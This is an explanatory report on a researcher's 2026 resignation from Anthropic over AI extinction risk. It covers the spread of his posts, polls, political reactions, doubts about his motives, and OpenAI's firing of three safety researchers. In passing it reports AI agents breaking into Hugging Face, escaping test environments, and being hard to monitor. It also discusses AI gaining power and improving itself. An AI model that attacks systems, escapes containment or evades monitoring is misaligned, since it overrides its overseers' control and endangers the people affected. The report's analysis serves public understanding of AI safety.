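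In the second post he predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. The claim newspapers quoted most came from the third post, where Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before 2030. He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but told him privately that they were afraid.

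He then explained why such people kept going. Many at OpenAI, he wrote, had not fully taken in what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic had taken it in, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. In the fifth post he called this a hubristic gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack" (its internal messaging system). Trying to solve alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend) at top speed, he argued, required extraordinary confidence that there was no better way.

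Coxon was more hopeful in the sixth post. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies easier to reach. He wrote that preventing a global race was harder and might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In the last post, he asked researchers at the companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without understanding its mind, and urged them to call for different conditions.

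Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about the danger. This is a little harsh, since Coxon proposed a temporary ban in his sixth post, but he did not say who would impose it or how anyone would check compliance.

The posts contained no new documents, test results or incidents. Coxon later told TIME, in an interview reprinted in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that "things are speeding up" and that "they're not under control". Most of the thread was opinion and forecast rather than disclosure. The exception was his report of what colleagues believed and said in private, which outsiders could not observe but other employees could confirm or deny.

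### His experience at the two companies

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text before its developers train it for particular tasks. He would have seen how quickly models were improving. He had less reason to know how well the safety teams' methods worked, though he could talk to the people who used them.

Reports disagree about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He says four months, and Kanchwala reports that he left two months short of Anthropic's six-month vesting cliff, which means he started in about early May. paddo also gives four months, but cites a contradictory Daily Caller report that he joined in July. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that he was surprised Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job".

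Four months is the most believable figure for Coxon's time at Anthropic. He knows when he started, the vesting date agrees with it, and Anthropic could easily have exposed a lie. If it is right, he had spent more than two and a half of the three years at OpenAI. His judgement of Anthropic's culture therefore rests on much less experience than his judgement of OpenAI's, and needs more support from other people.

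### The Anthropic staff who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon the same evening, writing that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

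Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, then posted his own thread in a personal capacity. He said that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan quotes him as saying that researchers had no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, a third Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

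These endorsements covered some of Coxon's claims much better than others.

| Coxon's claim | What Hubinger and Marks wrote |
|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Both agreed |
| This could happen by the end of the decade | Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, so it runs well past 2030 |
| Senior people are more afraid than they admit in public | Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority |
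| Anthropic carries on because it expects rivals to be less responsible | Marks said this of AI companies generally, and added commercial pressure |
| Many people at OpenAI have not taken in the stakes | No reported confirmation |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Hubinger wrote that Anthropic is trying its best |

Support from OpenAI was weaker. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution", and two members of its safety staff said in a personal capacity that they thought the companies should slow down, according to paddo. These statements don't confirm what Coxon wrote about attitudes inside OpenAI.

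Hubinger's most useful statement was that Anthropic had no plan. As the person in charge of alignment science, he was well placed to know whether one existed, and Anthropic could have contradicted him by publishing one. He also admitted this while employed by a company about to sell shares to the public. His 10% figure is less useful because it is a personal estimate that no document can confirm.

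The endorsements are weaker evidence that the danger is real. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of employees shared his views. But Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, also argued that people at these companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He accepted that AI would speed up research but expected much smaller gains than they did, because people would still have to allocate resources and AI would remain poor at some kinds of reasoning. If he is right, the three colleagues who endorsed Coxon may have absorbed the same view at work.

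Researchers outside that environment share the worry, however, and have given similar numbers. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control. The survey set no ten-year deadline, so Hubinger was considerably more pessimistic.

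### How far the posts spread

Harding reported in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* that the first post had 86 million views by the next morning. It passed 100 million that day and 150 million on 10 September. By 13 September it had 169 million views, about half of them from the first night, and had received 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts.

The Associated Press wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X counts views, including repeat views by the same person, so the true audience must have been smaller. Many people who never saw the posts learned of the story through news coverage. The following evening, according to Zeteo, Coxon told Anderson Cooper on CNN that he was less afraid of what current models could do than of AI making itself more intelligent.

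Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that even Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20% when he left Google in 2023, had not caused as much of a stir as Coxon. There are several proposed explanations for why Coxon, a little-known researcher, reached so many more people.

| Warning | After AI break-ins? | Did current staff agree publicly? | Said AI could kill everyone? | Views on X |
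|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | No | Altman conceded part of it | No | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | No | None reported | No, only that the world was "in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Yes | Staff wrote and signed it | No | Not known |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 169 million in five days |

Paddo credits the staff who agreed with Coxon. The timing is consistent with this, since most of the views came after Hubinger's reply. Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post and Marks about six hours after it, based on the posting times encoded in X's post identification numbers. But agreement among insiders cannot have been enough by itself, because more than 1,000 employees, some of them far more senior, had publicly shared the basic worry in July without causing anything similar.

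The July letter also makes it hard to attribute the effect of Coxon's resignation entirely to the hacking incidents. Its signatories published it a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when the news was fresh, while Coxon posted seven weeks after the disclosure. The break-ins probably still made his warning easier to believe, because readers now had a real example of an AI system doing something dangerous that nobody had asked for, which they lacked when Leike and Sharma gave their warnings.

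Lichtenberg adds that the public had turned against the industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Several pollsters found that opinion had shifted in February and March 2026. But Sharma resigned that February and got about a million views, so the shift would have needed time to have an effect. People who dislike data centres because of their electricity bills also have no particular reason to believe that AI will kill them, although they may be more willing to listen to criticism of the companies.

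Coxon's thread was much blunter than the July letter. The signatories wrote that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Coxon wrote "kill us all", which readers can understand without technical knowledge and newspapers can put in a headline. Lambert thinks fear contributed most to the thread's reach, because it makes the simplest story. But Hinton and others had talked about extinction before, so blunt words did not guarantee a huge audience.

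Coxon also had help with publicity. Eighteen minutes before his first post, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive that quoted him, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups of his plans beforehand and asked them to spread the word. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes the whole episode as orchestrated.

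Advance planning can explain a good first hour, but it does little to explain 169 million views. Many campaigns give a newspaper an early interview, and almost none get an audience of that size. Frances Haugen had a public relations firm and a legal charity behind her. Lambert thinks there was some coordination but that nobody involved expected the result.

X itself probably accounted for much of the reach of Coxon's post. Sharma's letter got about 5,000 reposts from a million views, or one for every 200, while Coxon's post got one for roughly every 1,000. Yet Coxon's post got at least 100 times as many views. One possible reason is that X's recommendation system kept showing it to people who did not follow anyone interested in AI. Such people would repost it less often, which would also explain the lower repost rate.

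Luck matters a great deal in such cases. Lichtenberg describes research on information cascades, in which people copy what they see others do rather than rely on their own judgement, so a small early lead can become a very large one. In a 2006 experiment by the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts, thousands of people chose songs on a website that split them into separate groups and showed them what earlier members of their own group had downloaded. The same song could be a hit in one group and a failure in another. If the evening of 8 September could be repeated many times, Coxon's post might sometimes stop at a few million views.

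Most plausibly, the incidents and the blunt wording made a large audience possible, Hubinger's quick reply gave journalists a second and more senior source, and X's recommendations enlarged the audience further. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed, because all were present at once. True and false claims can spread equally easily in this way, so the size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon was right.

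### What polls can show about his effect

The best available poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out three weeks later, on 30 September. In it, 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. Given several options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

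These figures come from a poll taken after Coxon resigned, so they cannot show that his resignation changed public opinion. The only published comparison with identical wording suggests that opinion changed little. In September 53% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% thought the opposite, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from its poll in March. The break-ins, the July letter and Coxon's resignation, the most widely seen in the industry's history, all happened between the two polls.

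That question was about daily life, so someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. Still, the poll gives other reasons to doubt that Coxon's particular fear had become the dominant one. 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, the danger Coxon had mainly warned about. The survival question was also easy to agree with, because a person may be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely.

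Even asking the same question about extinction in August and again in late September could not isolate Coxon's effect. Anyone who heard about him probably also heard about the hacked companies, and within days Amodei said on television that he mostly agreed with Coxon. The results of two polls of 1,000 adults each can also easily differ by four percentage points by chance. The polls would therefore probably not detect a true rise of two points, even though that would mean more than 5 million Americans had changed their minds.

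Comparing people who had heard of Coxon with people who had not would not solve this, since the first group follows the news more closely and may have been worried already. Engineers at X could make a better comparison by surveying users whose feeds included the post and similar users whose feeds left it out for arbitrary technical reasons. A researcher could also repeat a survey with people who had answered it just before 8 September, within a day or two of that date, while little else had changed.

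In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Only 3% trusted them a lot. This distrust should help an insider who accuses those leaders, because few people will take the company's word over the insider's. It may also hurt the insider, since people who distrust the whole industry may distrust anyone it has employed. The published results do not show which effect is larger, because they do not compare trust in former employees with trust in outside experts.

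Distrust of leaders could also explain why Coxon had more effect than the July letter. Amodei and other executives had signed the letter, so a suspicious reader could see it as a manoeuvre by the companies. Coxon had just left Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry.

### What politicians did, and what they had already planned

Politicians reacted within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had favoured light AI regulation, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" AI development, according to Lichtenberg. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* described a "freakout on Capitol Hill".

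Cruz's reaction is more informative than Bernie Sanders's, because Sanders had long criticized the industry. But calling something scary doesn't commit Cruz to voting for a restriction, even if he is alarmed.

Much of what looked like a response to Coxon's resignation was already under way. paddo notes that Sanders was already drafting his bill to pause AI development. Anthropic had called in June for a mechanism that would allow a globally coordinated pause, and by late July Altman had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. Members of Congress had also been working on a broader frontier AI bill. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that an aide to Representative Lori Trahan expected the bill to make companies do whatever an outside verification body considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The bill would also block state laws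 on AI model development for three years, which was its most disputed provision.

Coxon may have made these projects easier to promote, because a sponsor can more easily win colleagues' support for a bill when they have all read the same warning that week. Evidence of an effect would be a legislator who changed position, a hearing called because of the posts, or a clause added afterwards. Cruz's comment is the closest to a change of position, and the British proposals seem to have been new.

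The resignation did not sway President Trump, whose signature any federal law would normally need. Eight days later, Noah (2026) criticised him in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* for saying that AI needed no regulation. Noah also warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules, and the companies' support for the July letter had not eased that worry.

Investors may also have reacted to the resignation, though the evidence is thin. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. It listed in November at $1.5 trillion. AI shares had fallen over the summer for other reasons, and companies often miss early targets, so it would be rash to attribute the later date or lower valuation to his resignation.

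By December, the federal government was still trying to control frontier AI with laws that Congress had written for other purposes and industries, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The paper recommends that Congress set up a new expert agency instead. Almost three months after Coxon's warning, the temporary ban he had suggested was no closer to becoming law.

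## Questioning the motives of those who leave, 2024 to 2026

Coxon's posts contained no documents, so critics who doubted his warning had little to examine except Coxon himself. Within two days, some suspected him of helping Anthropic, and others suspected him of helping to wreck the whole industry. In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) found the speed of this reaction striking because heads of AI companies had given similar warnings.

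Critics of AI insiders mostly name five motives: money, marketing for the company, ideology, grievance, and fame or a better next job. It is hard to accuse Coxon of grievance, because he left by choice and Dario Amodei soon said he mostly agreed with Coxon. Helen Toner was easier to accuse, because she explained Sam Altman's dismissal only after she had lost the fight over it. Hetzner thought her remarks, taken alone, could look like sour grapes. Her best answer was that other insiders shared her doubts about Altman's honesty, as Tasha McCauley and Mira Murati later confirmed under oath.

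### Coxon's shares

The simplest suspicion about Coxon was that he stood to profit, because talk of all-powerful AI would raise Anthropic's valuation before its stock market listing. The day after he resigned, he told Mills that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested. Gizmodo noted that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation.

The Axios headline said that Coxon "gave up his equity", which makes his sacrifice sound like Daniel Kokotajlo's. Coxon had not yet earned the shares, but he was only two months from receiving the first of them. With a hypothetical grant of $4 million over four years, two more months of work would have brought him $500,000 in shares at about the time Anthropic listed. Someone who planned to profit from a public warning could have waited for the shares before resigning.

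His answer covers only Anthropic. He had spent more than two and a half years at OpenAI, long enough to pass its vesting cliff, so he may still own OpenAI units. If he does, he would lose money if his warning frightened investors and gain if it excited them. A complete answer to the charge would include what he holds in OpenAI and whether he has sold any.

### Marketing or sabotage

Ough describes a theory that alarm about AI benefits the companies that build it. Alarm excites investors and worries the public, and public worry leads to regulation. If the leading companies help shape the rules, compliance becomes too expensive for any new competitor to challenge them. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, wrote that the groundwork for a "psy op" had been laid long before and that Coxon's thread was "just the match that lit the fire".

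Coxon had denied in the thread that it was a marketing stunt, but someone running a marketing stunt would deny it too. His suggestion of a temporary ban on improving AI models is better evidence, because a ban would have hurt Anthropic much more than safety rules would. It might have preserved the company's lead over smaller competitors, but it would also have delayed the future models whose expected earnings had led investors to consider a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

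Musk was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher who alleged almost the opposite plot. Thayer called the thread the start of a "well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". He pointed out that the campaigners who spread Coxon's posts in the first minutes belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies. One network distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and another gets part of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both men have invested in Anthropic, and say they did so to help steer a more careful company.

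The investments are real, but they fit Thayer's theory badly. An Anthropic investor who pays campaigners to push for regulation that would destroy the AI industry would lose his own investment if they succeeded. Paying them makes much more sense if he is sincerely worried about AI than if he wants to get richer.

The Business Index's *Why an Anthropic Researcher's Exit Could Rattle AI's $2 Trillion Bet* (2026) treated the resignation as a threat to Anthropic's listing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was an advertisement. Coxon can't have intended the same seven posts both to raise the company's value and to destroy its business. These views mostly come from different critics, so the contradiction doesn't prove any one of them wrong. But it does show how easily critics can fit a motive to a warning after the fact, calling it marketing if Anthropic's valuation rises and sabotage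 if it falls. Messages between Coxon and Anthropic's communications staff, or between Coxon and the campaigners, would be better evidence of motive.

### His earlier links to effective altruism

The most detailed case against Coxon concerns what he believed before he worked in AI. In an essay of 15 September, the computer scientist Ben Goertzel argued that Coxon had belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much AI safety work. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI, so he has his own reasons to dislike calls for a halt.

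Goertzel gave two pieces of evidence. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two of the movement's funds. In 2022, the year before he joined OpenAI, he received $20,159 from a "long-term future scholarship" programme run by Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel's source for the award was the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, which had found it in the foundation's filings. He admitted that the exact figure was "online gossip", because records of individual recipients no longer seemed to be public. Thayer has worked for the same group, so his charges and Goertzel's may not be independent.

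The fellowship is weak evidence, since people can attend a college without sharing the views of everyone who funds it. The scholarship is stronger evidence, because its name suggests that Coxon already cared about the long-term future. It is trivial as a financial motive, since OpenAI employees on average earned that much in stock-based pay about every five days in 2025.

Goertzel thought Coxon's fears were "heartfelt" and praised his technical ability. But he complained that Coxon had interpreted everything he saw inside the companies through views he already held, while the public heard that an ordinary programmer had become alarmed by his own work. The first complaint is a charge of knowledge bias. The second applies better to the press coverage than to Coxon, whose seven posts did not describe a change of mind. Still, a sentence about his earlier views would have helped readers weigh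 the posts.

Goertzel also saw a plan behind Coxon's career. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, had long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. That advice might explain why Coxon joined, but not why he left, since resigning ended whatever influence he had inside. If he had been worried since 2022, his convictions alone can't explain why he resigned in September 2026 rather than a year earlier. Either something at work or public events changed his mind about staying, or he saw a good moment to be heard. Goertzel thought Coxon had timed his resignation for maximum effect, but offered no document to show it. Coxon himself told Wired that the response was due to "timing", pointing to the recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. That explains why people listened, whether or not he planned it.

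He had answered a milder version of the charge several days before Goertzel's essay appeared. When the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting", he told TIME that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", because the heads of AI companies had said similar things in public. This is a fair reply to the label, but it doesn't address whether his own views came from the movement.

Goertzel's evidence also counts against the marketing theory. If Coxon feared for the long-term future in 2022, he did not invent the fear to sell Anthropic shares in 2026. The same is true of many of his colleagues. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls joining Moskovitz's main grant-making organisation in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, to work on a set of hypotheses that someone summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

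### Who booked the interviews

On 24 September Pirate Wires, a publication that covers technology and politics, reported that Coxon had misled people about his publicity. It said he had insisted that he was not working with any third-party organisations while DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety campaigners, was booking his interviews. In *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, forum user SmokingJoe (2026) copied the Pirate Wires post announcing the story.

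All of this comes from unnamed sources. One, whom Pirate Wires described as having direct knowledge, also said the firm had booked Nate Soares for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The post gives the earlier denial as Coxon's answer and quotes nothing from the firm.

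Whether Coxon's denial was false depends mainly on when the firm began working for him. Someone in his position could easily accept a firm's help with the many requests that followed his thread. The denial was true if he made it on 9 September and the firm began booking his interviews a week later, but false if the firm was already working for him.

If the claim about Soares is true, the firm knew of the resignation in advance, but it could have heard from someone other than Coxon. He had given the *Wall Street Journal* an interview before he posted, so at least a few people already knew. A dated email or contract could settle the matter, but additional anonymous sources probably could not.

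There is nothing wrong with hiring a publicist, and having one did not make Frances Haugen's documents any less genuine. But the denial could damage Coxon, because many of his claims about private conversations depend on his word.

### Fame and the next job

A Wikipedia article about Coxon appeared the day after he resigned. Gizmodo called his interviews a "media tour" and said he would have more career choices than he had a week earlier. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he was due to testify to the City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had asked him to appear while it considered a package of AI bills.

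He told Wired that he might write independent commentary in the style of *AI 2027*, or work for an auditor or a regulator, and he told TIME much the same. Such work almost certainly pays less than training models at Anthropic. Goertzel took these plans as proof that his agenda was advocacy. But a person who believes that AI may soon kill everyone would probably want to do this work, and so would a person who enjoys media attention, so the plans are little evidence of his motive.

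A career in warning people is more of a reason to be careful with his later statements than with what he said in September, when he could have stayed at Anthropic and said nothing. Once he earns his living as a critic, he will lose standing and perhaps income if he decides that the danger was smaller than he thought. The same is true of other former insiders who have founded organisations around their forecasts, and of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose fund depends on rapid progress in AI.

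### What each motive puts in doubt

Money and fame mainly give a speaker reasons to say things he doesn't believe. Convictions he held before joining the company raise the problem of knowledge bias, meaning they may have skewed what he sincerely believes. A grievance can skew his beliefs and also give him a reason to misstate them. Help from a publicist doesn't do either, although it can make a warning seem more spontaneous than it was.

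An invented example shows how much an employee's earlier convictions can affect the weight of a resignation as evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is reckless. An employee who had no views on AI when she joined would resign in protest 10% of the time if the company were reckless and 1% of the time if it were careful. If she resigns, the observer should raise the estimate to 71%. A colleague who already feared AI when he joined would resign 30% of the time if the company were reckless and 15% of the time if it were careful. If he resigns instead, the observer should raise the estimate only to 33%. He is as sincere as she is, but his resignation is weaker evidence because he might well have left a careful company too.

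If either of them produced a memo showing that the company had skipped a promised test, and the company admitted the memo was genuine, the observer would have no reason to care which of them had found it. Kokotajlo's claim about Microsoft's tests in India is a real example, because his distrust of OpenAI stopped mattering once Microsoft confirmed the claim.

Some of Coxon's claims depend more on his credibility than others. Colleagues at Anthropic confirmed that people there believe AI could kill everyone, so that claim would still be supported even if the worst allegations about his publicity were true. His claim that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes has no such support, and there would be good reason to doubt it if he were proven to have lied about the public relations firm.

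His earlier convictions affect his judgements most. He told Mills that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", though he had not seen Anthropic do so. This is a general inference about how companies behave, and someone who had feared AI since 2022 would accept it more readily than a neutral observer. Others can examine it without trusting him, for example by checking whether companies shorten their tests when a competitor is about to release a model.

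Paddo concluded from Amodei's agreement with Coxon that the disagreement "was never about the facts". That is mostly right about the danger, but Amodei also published a plan to keep building. The two men therefore differ on whether it is responsible to continue, and each man's background and interests deserve attention on that question.

### The same questions for people who stay

Employees who tell the public that their company is careful have motives too, and some of them are stronger.

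| Possible bias | Someone who leaves and warns | Someone who stays and reassures |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Forfeits unvested shares but may keep vested ones | Owns shares that could fall if the public takes fright |
| Earlier convictions | May have feared AI before joining | May have joined believing that this company should build it |
| Career | Commentary, auditing or politics | Promotion, and good relations across the industry |
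| Help with publicity | Campaigners or a public relations firm | The company's communications staff |
| Personal feelings | Resentment | Loyalty to friends and colleagues |

If a warning cut Anthropic's share price by 5%, an employee with the average holding of about $44 million would lose about $2.2 million before tax. This incentive can affect what the public hears even if nobody lies. An employee with mild doubts can keep quiet, and she may find arguments for carrying on more convincing than she would if she owned no shares.

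Anthropic apparently sees the problem. In August 2026 Mills reported that the company was asking job candidates a blunt question about money because Amodei worried that people were joining for the wrong reasons. The question may discourage some applicants, but those who want the money have an obvious reason to give the answer the company hopes for.

People's beliefs can raise doubts about their decision to join an AI company as well as their decision to leave one. Carlsmith moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character after more than six years at Open Philanthropy, and he published his reasons. He showed the post to communications staff at both organisations first, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself. If a scholarship from the same network is a reason to discount Coxon's alarm, Carlsmith's years at Open Philanthropy are a reason to question his decision to join Anthropic.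 His openness makes that question easier to answer, because readers know what he believed beforehand.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, admitted in a post that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, but assured readers in the same post that it was trying its best. Readers can reasonably give the admission more weight, because it went against his financial interest while the assurance served that interest.

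Companies also make some reassuring statements in settings where they can be penalised for dishonesty. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that Anthropic had filed its registration statement with the American securities regulator by late October 2026. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in such a document, so a description of safety testing in it deserves more trust than the same description in an employee's post on X.

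## How AI companies answer insiders, up to the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Dario Amodei said he mostly agreed with him. About three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. AI companies have also answered insiders with silence, reassurance, apology and denial.

### Silence, reassurance, apology and denial

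In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on AI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. One unanswered request proves little, but OpenAI could have rebutted the estimate by publishing its own count of safety staff.

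Sam Altman answered Jan Leike's criticism that May with thanks and a promise to do better. That summer he repeated that OpenAI would devote 20% of its computing resources to safety, according to CapEdge. OpenAI had promised a 20% share to the Superalignment team, which no longer existed. Leike could tell whether his own team was getting its share, but a company-wide share is much harder to check because the company decides which work counts as "safety".

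When Altman apologized for the exit papers, OpenAI also made a reform that outsiders could verify. It had to notify former employees that it was releasing them from their promises, and any of them could show the notice to a reporter.

Denying a claim is risky if someone has evidence for it. Microsoft first denied Kokotajlo's claim about its tests in India, then admitted it was essentially true. That probably helped his credibility more than silence would have.

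### Anthropic's agreement with Coxon

The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine, but did not believe any company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Amodei and Anthropic had already accepted part of this.

| What Coxon wanted | Where Amodei and Anthropic stood |
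|---|---|
| Government action or a coordinated slowdown | Amodei signed the July letter asking Washington to support the tools for one |
| Perhaps a temporary ban on improving models | In June Anthropic called for a mechanism that would allow a coordinated global pause, which is not the same as asking for a pause |
| An end to the race to superintelligence | Amodei planned to keep building |
| Researchers demanding different conditions | Several Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon while still employed there |

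The main disagreement is over what a company should do until such an agreement exists. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety charter a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. It argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry and make it less safe. Coxon had called this reasoning a hubristic gamble.

Amodei's reply can be read as candid, since he had warned about AI for years and agreed with a damaging critic while his company was preparing to sell shares. It can also be read as the easiest way to limit the damage. Reporters look for a quarrel, and a chief executive who agrees does not give them one. Agreeing can also make the critic seem to be repeating the company's own message, which helps people who think the warnings are marketing.

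Both readings could be right. Amodei's record is good evidence that he thinks the danger is real, but his agreement with Coxon did not commit Anthropic to doing anything differently. In August, OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls. That is better evidence of concern because a delay costs money, though the halt was short and followed a serious incident.

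Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally would not apply to a rule that also bound its competitors. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the United States had a federal regulator. Anthropic could oppose the bill in good faith because it would not bind Chinese companies. But if Anthropic kept endorsing a coordinated slowdown while rejecting every specific proposal for one, the second reading would become much more convincing.

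### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

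Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had let two outside organisations, the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was their technical point of contact. Wang was a programme manager who, according to the researchers, had coined the term "pacing" for the kind of slowdown the July letter proposed.

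On 8 October the three published a letter and gave separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini report these accounts.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
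| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never removed it after she asked |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the dismissed researchers addressed a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They urged the company to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and to protect open discussion between its safety staff and those elsewhere. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or restricting its access.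 They also denied telling The Information about concerns, which it reported on 1 September, that OpenAI's new Astra model was hard to monitor.

On 9 October, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote that OpenAI did not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

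Later in the month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) says the researchers were suspected of leaking model designs, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

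That arrest may help explain why OpenAI was so strict, since a company that has just found a suspected spy will worry about messages it cannot read. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so using them does not prove a leak, but it does leave the researchers with less evidence to clear themselves. Greenblatt's employer was also one of the two organisations OpenAI had invited to examine its records, so it matters whether the chats concerned that investigation and what the researchers had permission to share. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

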